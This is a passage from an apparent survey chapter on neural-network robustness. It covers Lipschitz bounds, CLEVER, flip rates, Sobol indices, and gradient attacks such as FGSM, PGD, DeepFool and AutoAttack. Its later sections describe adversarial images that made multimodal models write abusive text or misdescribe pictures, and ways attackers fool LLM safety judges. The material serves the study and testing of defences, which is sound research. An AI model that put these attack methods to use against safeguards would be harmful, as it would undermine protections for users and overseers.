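A safe distance calculated from a local constant is justified only up to the radius within which the constant holds. If that radius is 0.1 and the calculated distance is 0.35, the justified distance is 0.1, because a larger perturbation could leave the region. A larger region allows a larger safe distance but usually has a larger constant, which reduces the calculated distance, so it makes sense to try several radii and keep the largest justified distance.

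### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The quickest way to get a guaranteed limit for a network is to multiply the limits for its layers. If one layer can lengthen a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, the two together can lengthen it by at most a factor of 6. The usual units between layers, ReLUs, replace negative numbers with zero and never lengthen a change. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper limit on the global constant.

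Power iteration is the standard way to compute the norm of a layer. It starts with a random direction and applies the weight matrix and its transpose in turn, which turns it towards the direction the layer stretches most. The error shrinks fastest when the largest singular value is well above the second largest. Until the iteration converges, the result may be slightly too low, so a strict guarantee has to allow for this error.

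The product can be far too high because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose that the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and that the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10:

diag(0.1, 10) × diag(10, 0.1) = diag(1, 1)

Each of the two layers has a spectral norm of 10, so the product rule gives a bound of 100. The combined map returns its input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would still have a constant of 1, but the product rule would give a bound of 10²⁰.

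Real networks can be just as extreme. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) generated a random network with 30 layers of 128 units. The layer norms multiplied to about 3 × 10¹⁰, but the gradient norm at the input under study was 0.0015. The gradient at one point does not show how steep the network is elsewhere, but they also proved limits close to 0.0015 for small regions around that input. The product therefore gives almost no information about the network's behaviour in those regions.

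Loose constants for the units inflate the product further. Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier paper gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped unit, as 1, although the exact value is 1/4. Using 1/4 lowers the product by a factor of 4 for each layer of sigmoid units.

Their review also contains a new bound for networks whose connections branch and merge. Constants multiply along a chain and add where branches meet. Many modern networks contain blocks that add their input to their output. The constant of such a block is at most 1 plus the constant of the part that the input bypasses. Even if that part has a constant of only 0.5, the bound for fifty such blocks in a row is 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million.

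The product of layer norms can move in the opposite direction from the Jacobian norm. In 2025, Luo and colleagues published a mathematical model of training in which noisier labels lower the product. Novak and colleagues had found that random labels raise the average Jacobian norm. These results need not conflict, because the product depends only on the weights, while the average Jacobian norm also depends on where the test pictures lie.

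### Exact constants and LipSDP

Computing the exact constant is possible only for some networks. Luo and colleagues report a proof by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. Part of the difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, each with its own gradient. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that even a good approximation can't be computed quickly in general, unless a common conjecture about computing time is false. Their method, LipMIP, finds exact local constants for ReLU networks but needs a lot of computation.

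Virmaux and Scaman also proposed SeqLip, which lowers the product of norms by accounting for how closely the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. In trained networks, these directions are not independent. If they were random and independent, the estimate for a network with L layers would fall by a factor of about π^(L−1), which is nearly 30,000 for ten layers. SeqLip is slow. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, it did not finish within ten minutes even on a network with five layers of 40 units.

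LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, gives a tighter guarantee by using what the units can and cannot do. Suppose that the input to a ReLU changes by u and its output changes by v. Since v always lies between 0 and u, the product v(u − v) is never negative. LipSDP assigns a weight λ ≥ 0 to each unit and looks for the smallest L for which

L² × ‖input change‖² − ‖output change‖² ≥ sum of λv(u − v) over all units

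The inequality must hold for every value of v, including values that no ReLU could produce. This requirement makes the problem solvable by semidefinite programming, an efficient form of optimisation, but may make L higher than necessary. The sum is never negative for real ReLUs, so the output change cannot exceed L times the input change.

The two-layer example shows how much this can gain. With ReLUs between the layers, the true constant is still 1. Let a and b be the changes to the two inputs, and let v₁ and v₂ be the changes to the outputs of the two ReLUs. With weights of 0.02 and 200 and with L = 1, the left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side becomes

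(a − 0.1v₁)² + (b − 10v₂)²

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant of 1, compared with 100 from the product rule. A cheaper variant uses the same weight for all units of a layer. In this example it gives about 50, because the two units need very different weights.

The 2019 paper also included a version with weights that link different units, but other researchers later found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by giving each unit a separate weight, as in the calculation above.

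The main drawback of LipSDP is that the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani split the large problem into a series of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. They also limit the calculation to a ball around one input. For example, if a ReLU's input is 3 at the centre and can change by at most 2 within the ball, the unit stays active throughout and acts as a linear function. Treating such units as linear narrows the range of behaviour that the guarantee has to cover.

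In their 30-layer network, the guaranteed limit fell by many orders of magnitude as the ball shrank, and for small balls it approached the gradient norm at the centre. No valid limit can be lower than that norm, so the limit for small balls could hardly be improved.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested a small network for handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 units. The product of its layer norms was about 236. For the 20 digits they sampled, local constants gave safe distances that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product. They compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one trained with a penalty on large derivatives. The penalised network had lower local constants and failed less often under attack at every perturbation size they tried, from 1/256 to 1/2 in the Euclidean norm. So far, their method handles only plain feedforward networks, not convolutional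 networks or networks with bypasses.

### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives up the guarantee in exchange for speed on large networks. It estimates a local Lipschitz constant from a sample of gradients:

1. Choose a ball around the input and a rival class.
2. Draw random points in the ball, in batches, and compute the gradient of the score difference at each point.
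3. Record the largest gradient norm in each batch.
4. Fit a probability distribution to these maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate, up to the radius of the ball, to get the score.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods from yearly records. The theory allows only three types of distribution for the maxima of large samples. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull type, which has a finite upper end point. The estimate can therefore be higher than any gradient in the sample.

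Luo and colleagues judge that such estimates are often close to the true local constant but do not prove it. If a steep region fills one millionth of the ball, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 random points will all miss it. If nothing in the rest of the ball indicates the steep region, the fitted distribution will not include it either.

Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that flat gradients can make CLEVER overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a model. Attacks that follow the gradient can fail for the same reason. For example, if the linear model first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.01, the pixel values of 0.50 and 0.51 and the score of 0.5 stay the same. But very small changes now have no effect at almost every point, so the gradient there is zero. Random sampling then gives an estimated Lipschitz constant of zero and a safe distance equal to the ball's radius. Yet shifting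 each pixel by just over 0.005 in the direction that lowers the score turns every 0.51 into 0.50 and every 0.50 into 0.51. The score drops to −0.5, and the label changes.

Weng and colleagues replied with an extension of CLEVER for models with steps that lack a usable derivative. When computing the gradient, the tester replaces such a step with a smooth approximation. In the example, the tester would treat the rounding as if it returned each pixel unchanged. The gradient is then the list of weights again, and the estimated distance in the maximum norm is 0.005, which is correct.

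In the Euclidean norm, the same repair gives 0.5, which is too high. Rounding turns a shift of just over 0.005 into a change of 0.01, so an attacker needs to shift only slightly more than half of the pixels by that amount, a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 0.35. The reply therefore answers the objection that CLEVER cannot handle flat gradients, but not the objection that an estimate is no guarantee. The repair also depends on the tester noticing the step that causes the problem and choosing a good substitute.

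ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 is similarly cautious about a related 2022 method, which also applies extreme value theory to local Lipschitz constants. It recommends such methods for comparing models, but not for assessing one model's robustness in absolute terms.

### Flip rates

Testers can also measure the flip rate, which is the share of comparisons in which two versions of an input receive different labels. This requires neither gradients nor the correct label, and it works for any model that returns a label. The ISO/IEC draft describes tests of this kind, in which the organisation sets an acceptable failure rate in advance. The draft also suggests increasing random noise step by step to find the level at which the output changes.

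ImageNet-P, a test collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies the idea to short sequences of frames in which a picture changes gradually, for example by rotating, tilting or brightening. For most sequences, the tester compares the model's prediction for each frame with its prediction for the frame before. Frames in random-noise sequences have no natural order, so the tester compares each prediction with the one for the first frame instead. The final score is the model's flip rate divided by AlexNet's, so 50% means half as many flips as AlexNet.

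The measured rate of change can depend heavily on which frame each output is compared with. If a model labels five frames cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, the label differs from the previous frame's in one of four comparisons, or 25%, which reflects flicker. It differs from the first frame's in three of four, or 75%, which reflects how long the original label is missing.

A low flip rate does not imply correct labels, since a model that always outputs "cat" never flips. It also does not rule out harmful perturbations that are rare under random noise. In the original linear model, plainly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel changes the label only about 0.6% of the time, but a computed change of just over 0.005 per pixel changes it every time.

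### Sobol indices

Engineers often want to know which inputs cause most of the variation in an output, for instance whether temperature or load affects a bearing's wear more. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 2 gives this as one purpose of sensitivity analysis and says that analysts should compare the result with what they already know about the system's expected performance.

Sobol indices, which carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer the question by dividing up the variance of the output y. The first-order index of the input xᵢ is

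Sᵢ = variance of (mean of y for a given xᵢ) / variance of y

To find the numerator, one fixes xᵢ, averages y over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies across values of xᵢ. An index of 0.6 means the input accounts for 60% of the variance in y on its own.

Suppose the inputs to the linear model are independent and each has variance σ². Each input contributes 0.01² × σ² = 0.0001σ² to the variance of the score. The 10,000 contributions add up to σ², so each index is 1/10,000. An engineer who dropped every input with an index below 1% would drop them all, although changing them all at once by 0.005 each can flip the decision.

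The calculation is correct, but it does not find the worst perturbation. The indices are also shares, not amounts, so multiplying every weight by 100 would make the score 100 times as sensitive but leave every index at 1/10,000.

First-order indices can miss inputs that affect the output only in combination. Let y be the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average of y is zero whichever value the first input has, so that input's first-order index is zero, and the same holds for the second. Total-effect indices also count the variance caused by an input's interactions with other inputs, and here both are 1. In the linear model, each input's total-effect index equals its first-order index because the inputs do not interact.

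Sobol indices are better suited to an engineering model with a dozen separate physical inputs than to a model that takes images. A common sampling scheme needs N(k + 2) model runs for k inputs and a sample size of N, or about 10 million runs for 10,000 pixels and a sample size of 1,000. The standard calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

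### What each measure can and cannot show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | The average effect of very small random noise at one input | The effect of larger or worst-case changes; a confident mistake may have a tiny norm |
| Spread of the Jacobian's singular values, as in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) | Whether a few input directions account for most of the sensitivity | Behaviour further from the input, or whether the label changes |
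| Product of layer norms, which Luo and colleagues (2026) extend to branching networks | A quick, guaranteed limit on the global Lipschitz constant | The actual sensitivity, which may be many orders of magnitude lower |
| LipSDP, with one weight per unit as in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) | A tighter guaranteed limit on the global constant | How much less sensitive the network is near a particular input; the cost is high for deep networks |
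| LipMIP | The exact local constant of a ReLU network | Results for large networks at an acceptable cost |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) | A guaranteed limit within a ball around one input, at a cost proportional to depth | Anything outside the ball; it does not yet cover convolutional networks |
| CLEVER | An estimate of the safe distance for large networks, useful for comparing models | A guarantee; flat gradients can make the estimate far too high |
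| Flip rate | How often the label changes under a particular kind of noise or between successive frames | Whether the label is correct, or whether a rare or deliberate change can flip it |
| Sobol indices | Which inputs account for the variance of the output under stated input distributions | The absolute size of the variation, or the worst combination of many small changes |

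## How adversarial examples are found and measured

Researchers find adversarial examples by searching the perturbation set for an altered input that the model gets wrong. They call this search an attack, even when they only want to test the model. A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of a small perturbation and a flip rate measures the effect of random ones, but neither identifies a specific harmful perturbation. If the search finds one, the model is not robust at the original input. If it finds none, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak. Accuracy under attack therefore equals or exceeds the true robust accuracy.

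Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In *Position*, a critical assessment of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to alter inputs so that they got past trained classifiers, including a detector of malicious PDF files. The photographs that Szegedy and colleagues altered that same year drew far more attention because the changes were so small.

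### Two ways to state the problem

The first version of the search fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the greatest loss:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true label of x. The second version looks for the smallest change that alters the decision:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

The fixed-size version gives a pass or fail for each picture, and the share of passes is the accuracy under attack. The smallest-change version gives a distance for each picture, so a tester can calculate the accuracy at any limit. If the distances for four correctly classified pictures are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, two of the four are still classified correctly when changes are limited to 0.03.

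For the linear model with 10,000 inputs, both problems have exact answers. For deep networks, finding an exact answer for a single picture can take an impractical amount of computing, so almost all attacks produce a good perturbation that may not be the best one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only its outputs.

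### The fast gradient sign method

The noise on the panda photograph came from the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It needs one gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every input value by the full limit ε in the direction of its sign.
4. Cut off any value that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.

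Without the cut-off, FGSM changes the input x to x + ε × sign(gradient). It uses only the signs of the gradient's entries because, under the maximum norm, the worst perturbation of a linear function shifts every entry of the input by the full ε. FGSM therefore finds the worst perturbation of a linear model in one step.

In a neural network, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the network's behavior at the far side of the perturbation set. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels and the starting margin is 1. Along the direction FGSM picks, the margin falls by 0.75 per level for the first two levels and then rises by 0.75 per level. After two levels, the margin is −0.5 and the label has changed. But the full step of 8 levels ends at a margin of 1 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 4, which makes the picture look safer than it did at the start.

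### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, avoids this failure by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Move every input value by a small step in the direction of the sign of its current gradient.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set if it has left it.
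4. Repeat, and keep the altered input with the highest loss.

Projected gradient descent is called descent, although the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses typical settings: a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps of 2/255 each. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four steps in the same direction. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of its gradient then changes, the next step takes it to 106.

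Projection is just as simple for the Euclidean norm. If δ has length 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the attacker multiplies every entry of δ by 0.5/0.8, which shortens it to 0.5 without changing its direction.

Running PGD for 100 steps on each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 takes a million gradient calculations, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. From a random start, PGD can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though another allowed perturbation would raise it more, so careful testers restart it several times. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and a method by Carlini and Wagner, and counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

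### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

DeepFool addresses the smallest-change version. At each step it treats every class score as linear, using the current gradients, and calculates how far away the boundary with each rival class would then be. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the exact solution for a linear classifier. Let g be the amount by which the current class leads a rival, and let v be the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the leading class's score. The shortest step to the boundary between the two is

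δ = (g / ‖v‖²) × v

and its length is g/‖v‖. DeepFool takes the shortest of these steps over all rivals, recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes.

The nearest boundary may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. If that class trails the top class by 1 and its gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 1. If a third class trails by 3 but its gradient difference has length 6, its boundary is at distance 0.5, so DeepFool moves towards the third class.

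In the linear model, this step is the change of 0.005 per pixel that brings the score to zero. For a network, the length of the final perturbation is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary, since the path may have led to one farther away.

### Random signs in 10,000 dimensions

In the linear model, changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.005 flips the decision if every change pushes the score toward the boundary. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score moves with a standard deviation of only about 0.005. The boundary is 0.5 away, or 100 standard deviations. With changes of exactly 0.005, the score reaches the boundary only if all 10,000 changes happen to push it that way, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

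Random signs can still flip the label if the changes are large enough. For a 1% chance of a flip, the standard deviation must be about 0.5/2.33 = 0.215, which requires changing each pixel by 0.215. That is 43 times the size of the computed change and plainly visible.

Fawzi and colleagues derived the general rule. Let the boundary be flat and at distance r from the picture, and let an arrow of length 1 point straight at it. Someone who walks a distance t in a random direction gets closer to the boundary only by t times the component of that direction along the arrow. A direction in d dimensions has d components whose squares add up to 1. No component is special, so each squared component is 1/d on average, and the component along the arrow has a typical size of 1/√d. To cover the distance r, the walker therefore needs

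t ≈ r × √d

With r = 0.5 and d = 10,000, the distance is about 50, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.5. This distance is about 100 times r, which is a typical factor, but the factor varies widely between individual random directions.

Fawzi and colleagues use the term semi-random noise for changes that are partly random and partly computed. The attacker receives m random directions and may combine them in the most harmful way. The length of the perturbation needed to change the label then falls to about r × √(d/m), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length needed when the attacker can use all of them. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as r, even though the attacker cannot use 99% of the dimensions. In one demonstration, the researchers built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and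 "2016". The network labelled the altered photograph "pineapple", although a viewer could not tell it from the original.

The rule requires a network's boundaries to be nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it. When the number of random directions, m, is 1% of the number of inputs, d, their proof requires this radius to be at least about 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. For a single random direction and 10,000 inputs, the radius must be at least 50,000 times that distance.

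They tested the prediction on four networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each and m between 1% and 100% of d. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case. They could not measure the curvature directly, but two-dimensional cross-sections showed almost straight boundaries except where three classes meet. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the square-root rule to two common kinds of random noise, and experiments on deep networks again agree with the predictions.

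### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

Fawzi and colleagues emphasise that a picture can lie very close to the boundary and still resist random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe the same geometry but emphasise that a model with any noticeable error rate in noise must have a boundary close by, so adversarial examples there should be no surprise.

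Let each input receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the noise along the arrow to a flat boundary matters, and it also has standard deviation σ, whatever the number of inputs. If μ is the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary, the distance r follows from the normal distribution:

r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a share μ of a standard normal distribution lies, and for 1% it is about −2.33. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore means that the boundary is 0.23 from the clean picture. In a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy copy is. The formula also gives the correct distance of 0.5 for the linear model with 10,000 inputs. Noise of 0.2 per pixel changes that model's label 0.6% of the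 time, Φ⁻¹(0.6%) is about −2.5, and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with distances found by PGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most pictures, the distance was close to the prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. A tester who uses the formula has to count errors of every kind, because the nearest error may belong to a different class from the one counted. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture received the label "miniature poodle". This rate predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189, but a search that allowed any wrong class found the label "indri" at 0.024.

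A second result in the paper does not assume a flat boundary. A theorem about the normal distribution shows that if the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance of −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. This bound holds for every model, but it applies to the noisy pictures, not the clean one at their centre.

The two papers lead to different but compatible advice for noise tests. The square-root rule implies that noise of the same size as the feared perturbation is nearly useless as a substitute for an attack. If 1,000 copies of the linear model's picture with noise of 0.005 per pixel produce no error, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. By the formula, the boundary is then more than about 0.014 away, but the actual distance is 0.5, and a much weaker model would pass the same test. Ford and colleagues' result implies that the tester should raise the noise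 until errors appear, then use that noise level to estimate the distance. Errors at moderate noise are good evidence that small harmful changes exist, but a lack of errors is weaker evidence that they don't, since a curved boundary can come close to the picture in a few directions that random noise hardly ever takes.

Ford and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits that had become more robust to small computed changes but no better at classifying noisy images. Details of the test can also affect measured robustness. One ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of pictures with severe Gaussian noise when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% when the pictures came from the compressed files that the benchmark distributes, although a viewer can hardly tell the two versions apart.

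Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that adversarial errors differ in kind from ordinary test errors. They built an artificial visual task in which the true boundary between the classes was known. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near that boundary, where people would also hesitate, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when the researchers allowed only changes that kept the picture a possible example of the task, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The noise formula can thus account for how far away the errors are, but not for why a network makes errors that no person would make.

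### Masked gradients

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all use gradients to find adversarial examples, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, without moving the decision boundary. Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated. For example, the linear model with rounded pixels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of the nine relied on this effect, and the researchers designed attacks to get around it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the three forms that they identified:

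- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation, as in the extension of CLEVER.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence shifts, resizes or otherwise alters the picture at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that pass the picture through a network many times in a row, so that the derivatives multiply to enormous or tiny numbers. The attacker looks for a different way to describe the input that avoids the long chain.

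Testers can look for results that a properly working attack should not produce. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats a successful black-box attack on a model that resists white-box attacks as a strong sign of masking. Athalye and colleagues listed this sign and four others: one large step works better than many small ones, random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses, raising the limit on the size of the change does not lead to more errors, and an attack with no limit fails on some pictures. The last is suspicious because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

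These five signs can expose masking but cannot rule it out, because they do not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. They point in particular to defences that inject random noise into the network.

Testing a defence with random noise provides a check that is independent of gradient-based attacks, because adding noise requires no gradient. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy on noisy images, a problem their developers could have noticed with a test that takes a few lines of code.

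### AutoAttack

Before 2020, most research groups chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, and a badly chosen step size could make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices by combining four attacks that need no tuning. It counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other lowers the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 20 doesn't change this ratio, whereas the gradient of the usual loss can shrink to zero when a model is very confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, alters randomly chosen square patches and keeps a change if the model's scores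 get worse. Because it uses no gradients, it can also make progress on the linear model with rounded pixels.

*RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, reports that when a large study re-examined published results using AutoAttack, almost all of the robustness figures were lower than in the original publications. According to its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard does not accept models whose calculations involve randomness or an optimisation loop, because such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. The organisers also invite attacks tailored to a single model, especially where AutoAttack warns that it may have overestimated robustness.

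An early edition of the RobustBench table, from 2020, shows that some published claims of robustness failed under standard testing. One defence from that year's conferences classified 93.79% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 0.26% under attack. Three others scored between 0% and 1.35% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network, which they had trained on PGD examples, scored 44.04%, and the leading entry scored 65.87%.

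### The leading results

*VanillaBench* collected the leaderboard's results in July 2026. The same method, MeanSparse, leads in all four categories, each time with a different or differently trained network:

| Test pictures | Norm and limit | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
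| CIFAR-100 | Maximum norm, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | Maximum norm, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. Even in the best-studied category, CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the leading model classifies about one picture in five correctly when it is unaltered but incorrectly after an attacker changes it slightly. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may not include later progress.

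A robustness score applies only to the perturbation limit used in the test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained on PGD examples correctly classified 46.95% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A model that does well under one norm can still fail under another, so Auto-ART tests each model under several norms and perturbation sizes.

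The order of the top models is less certain than their precise scores make it look. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month before VanillaBench, ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, one by Bartoldson and colleagues that has the same network design as the MeanSparse entry. The paper's own tests used a quarter of the test images and left out the FAB attack, and gave accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

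Tailored attacks would also be useful for testing the leading entries. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a filter to a trained network. For each internal feature, the filter replaces values close to the average with the average. If a feature averages 2 and the filter covers a range of 0.1 on either side, a value of 2.07 becomes 2. This is meant to block small perturbations, and often does. But the filter's derivative is zero within that range, as with rounding, so a gradient-based attack may miss perturbations that do get through. AutoAttack's gradient-free part gives some protection against this error, but an attack that replaces the filter with a smooth approximation would be a more direct test.

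### Images shown to multimodal models

The leaderboard's models choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas multimodal models accept pictures and text and answer in sentences. The same search can be applied to their image inputs, because pixel values can change gradually and gradients can guide the change. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues computed changes to pictures that made openly available multimodal models write abusive text their training should have prevented.

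Attackers cannot see the weights of commercial models, so they compute an adversarial change on other models and hope that it carries over. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). They used public image encoders to adjust one picture until random crops of it had encodings similar to those of a second picture. They reported success rates above 90% in making OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe the altered picture as if it showed the second one. The experiment shows that withholding the weights was not enough to protect these models. OpenAI has since replaced them, and the success rates may not apply to their successors.

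### Are norm-bounded changes realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, argued that the standard problem describes few real attackers. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of a given original. They can crop the picture, mirror it or add a border, and often they can choose which picture to use. If a filter misses 5% of forbidden pictures, an attacker who tries one after another will need 20 attempts on average to get one through without perturbing it.

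Practitioners have expressed similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but one respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". The paper attributes these doubts to the usual assumptions about attackers and a lack of tools for studying how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

The main reply is that a model must resist small changes, even if that is not sufficient. An attacker who may crop, mirror and repaint a picture may also change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Enlarging the perturbation set cannot raise robust accuracy, so a model that fails on the small set also fails on the large one. Rando and colleagues add that the fixed limit gave researchers a common measure for comparing methods. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason for the tests that does not depend on attackers: models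 that beat people on ordinary pictures can do no better than guessing after changes that would not mislead a person, so the tests measure a difference between human and machine decisions that ordinary accuracy does not capture.

The reply justifies using small changes as a minimum test, but it does not justify treating a better score as progress towards security, because a model can improve on small changes and get worse on others. Ford and colleagues found that a network trained on adversarial examples correctly classified 55% of CIFAR-10 pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. They recommend reporting results for fog, blur, contrast and similar changes alongside results under attack. A developer with a particular use in mind can also start by listing the changes that an attacker or the weather could make to the input.

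### Why evaluation has become harder

Rando and colleagues argue that evaluation has become harder with the shift from classifiers to large general-purpose models, even though the older problem of norm-bounded changes is still largely unsolved. With a classifier, a tester knows the correct label, the limit on the perturbation and the model's weights, but any of these can be missing for the newer models.

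An attack on a language model is scored by whether the free-form answer is harmful, since there is no correct label to compare it with. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, the judge. The judge may count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss every harmful answer that the judge misses.

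An attack on an image classifier has to keep its changes small, because if it turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" would be the correct label. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the input was, so researchers testing for harmful answers let attackers submit almost anything, including text, for which gradient-based searches work less well. Rando and colleagues report that people still find more effective attacks of this kind than automated methods do, whereas automated attacks outperform people on image classifiers. A failed automated search for inputs that produce harmful answers is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed run of AutoAttack on an image classifier.

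Results on closed models are harder to reproduce because a company can change its model or filters without notice, so a second team may be testing a different system from the first. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a defence's effect on usefulness also has to be measured. This is harder too, because no single test set covers everything people do with a general-purpose model.

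The paper also presents the opposing view, that researchers have finally moved from a toy problem to real security and that the difficulty comes with this move. It proposes separating studies of real systems from studies that claim scientific progress on defences. A study of a real system can be valuable without an exact definition of harm if the danger is clear. A study that claims scientific progress should use a problem with a precise goal and a bounded attacker, as the norm-bounded tests did, so that others can check whether a defence works.

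## Proofs and statistical tests of stability

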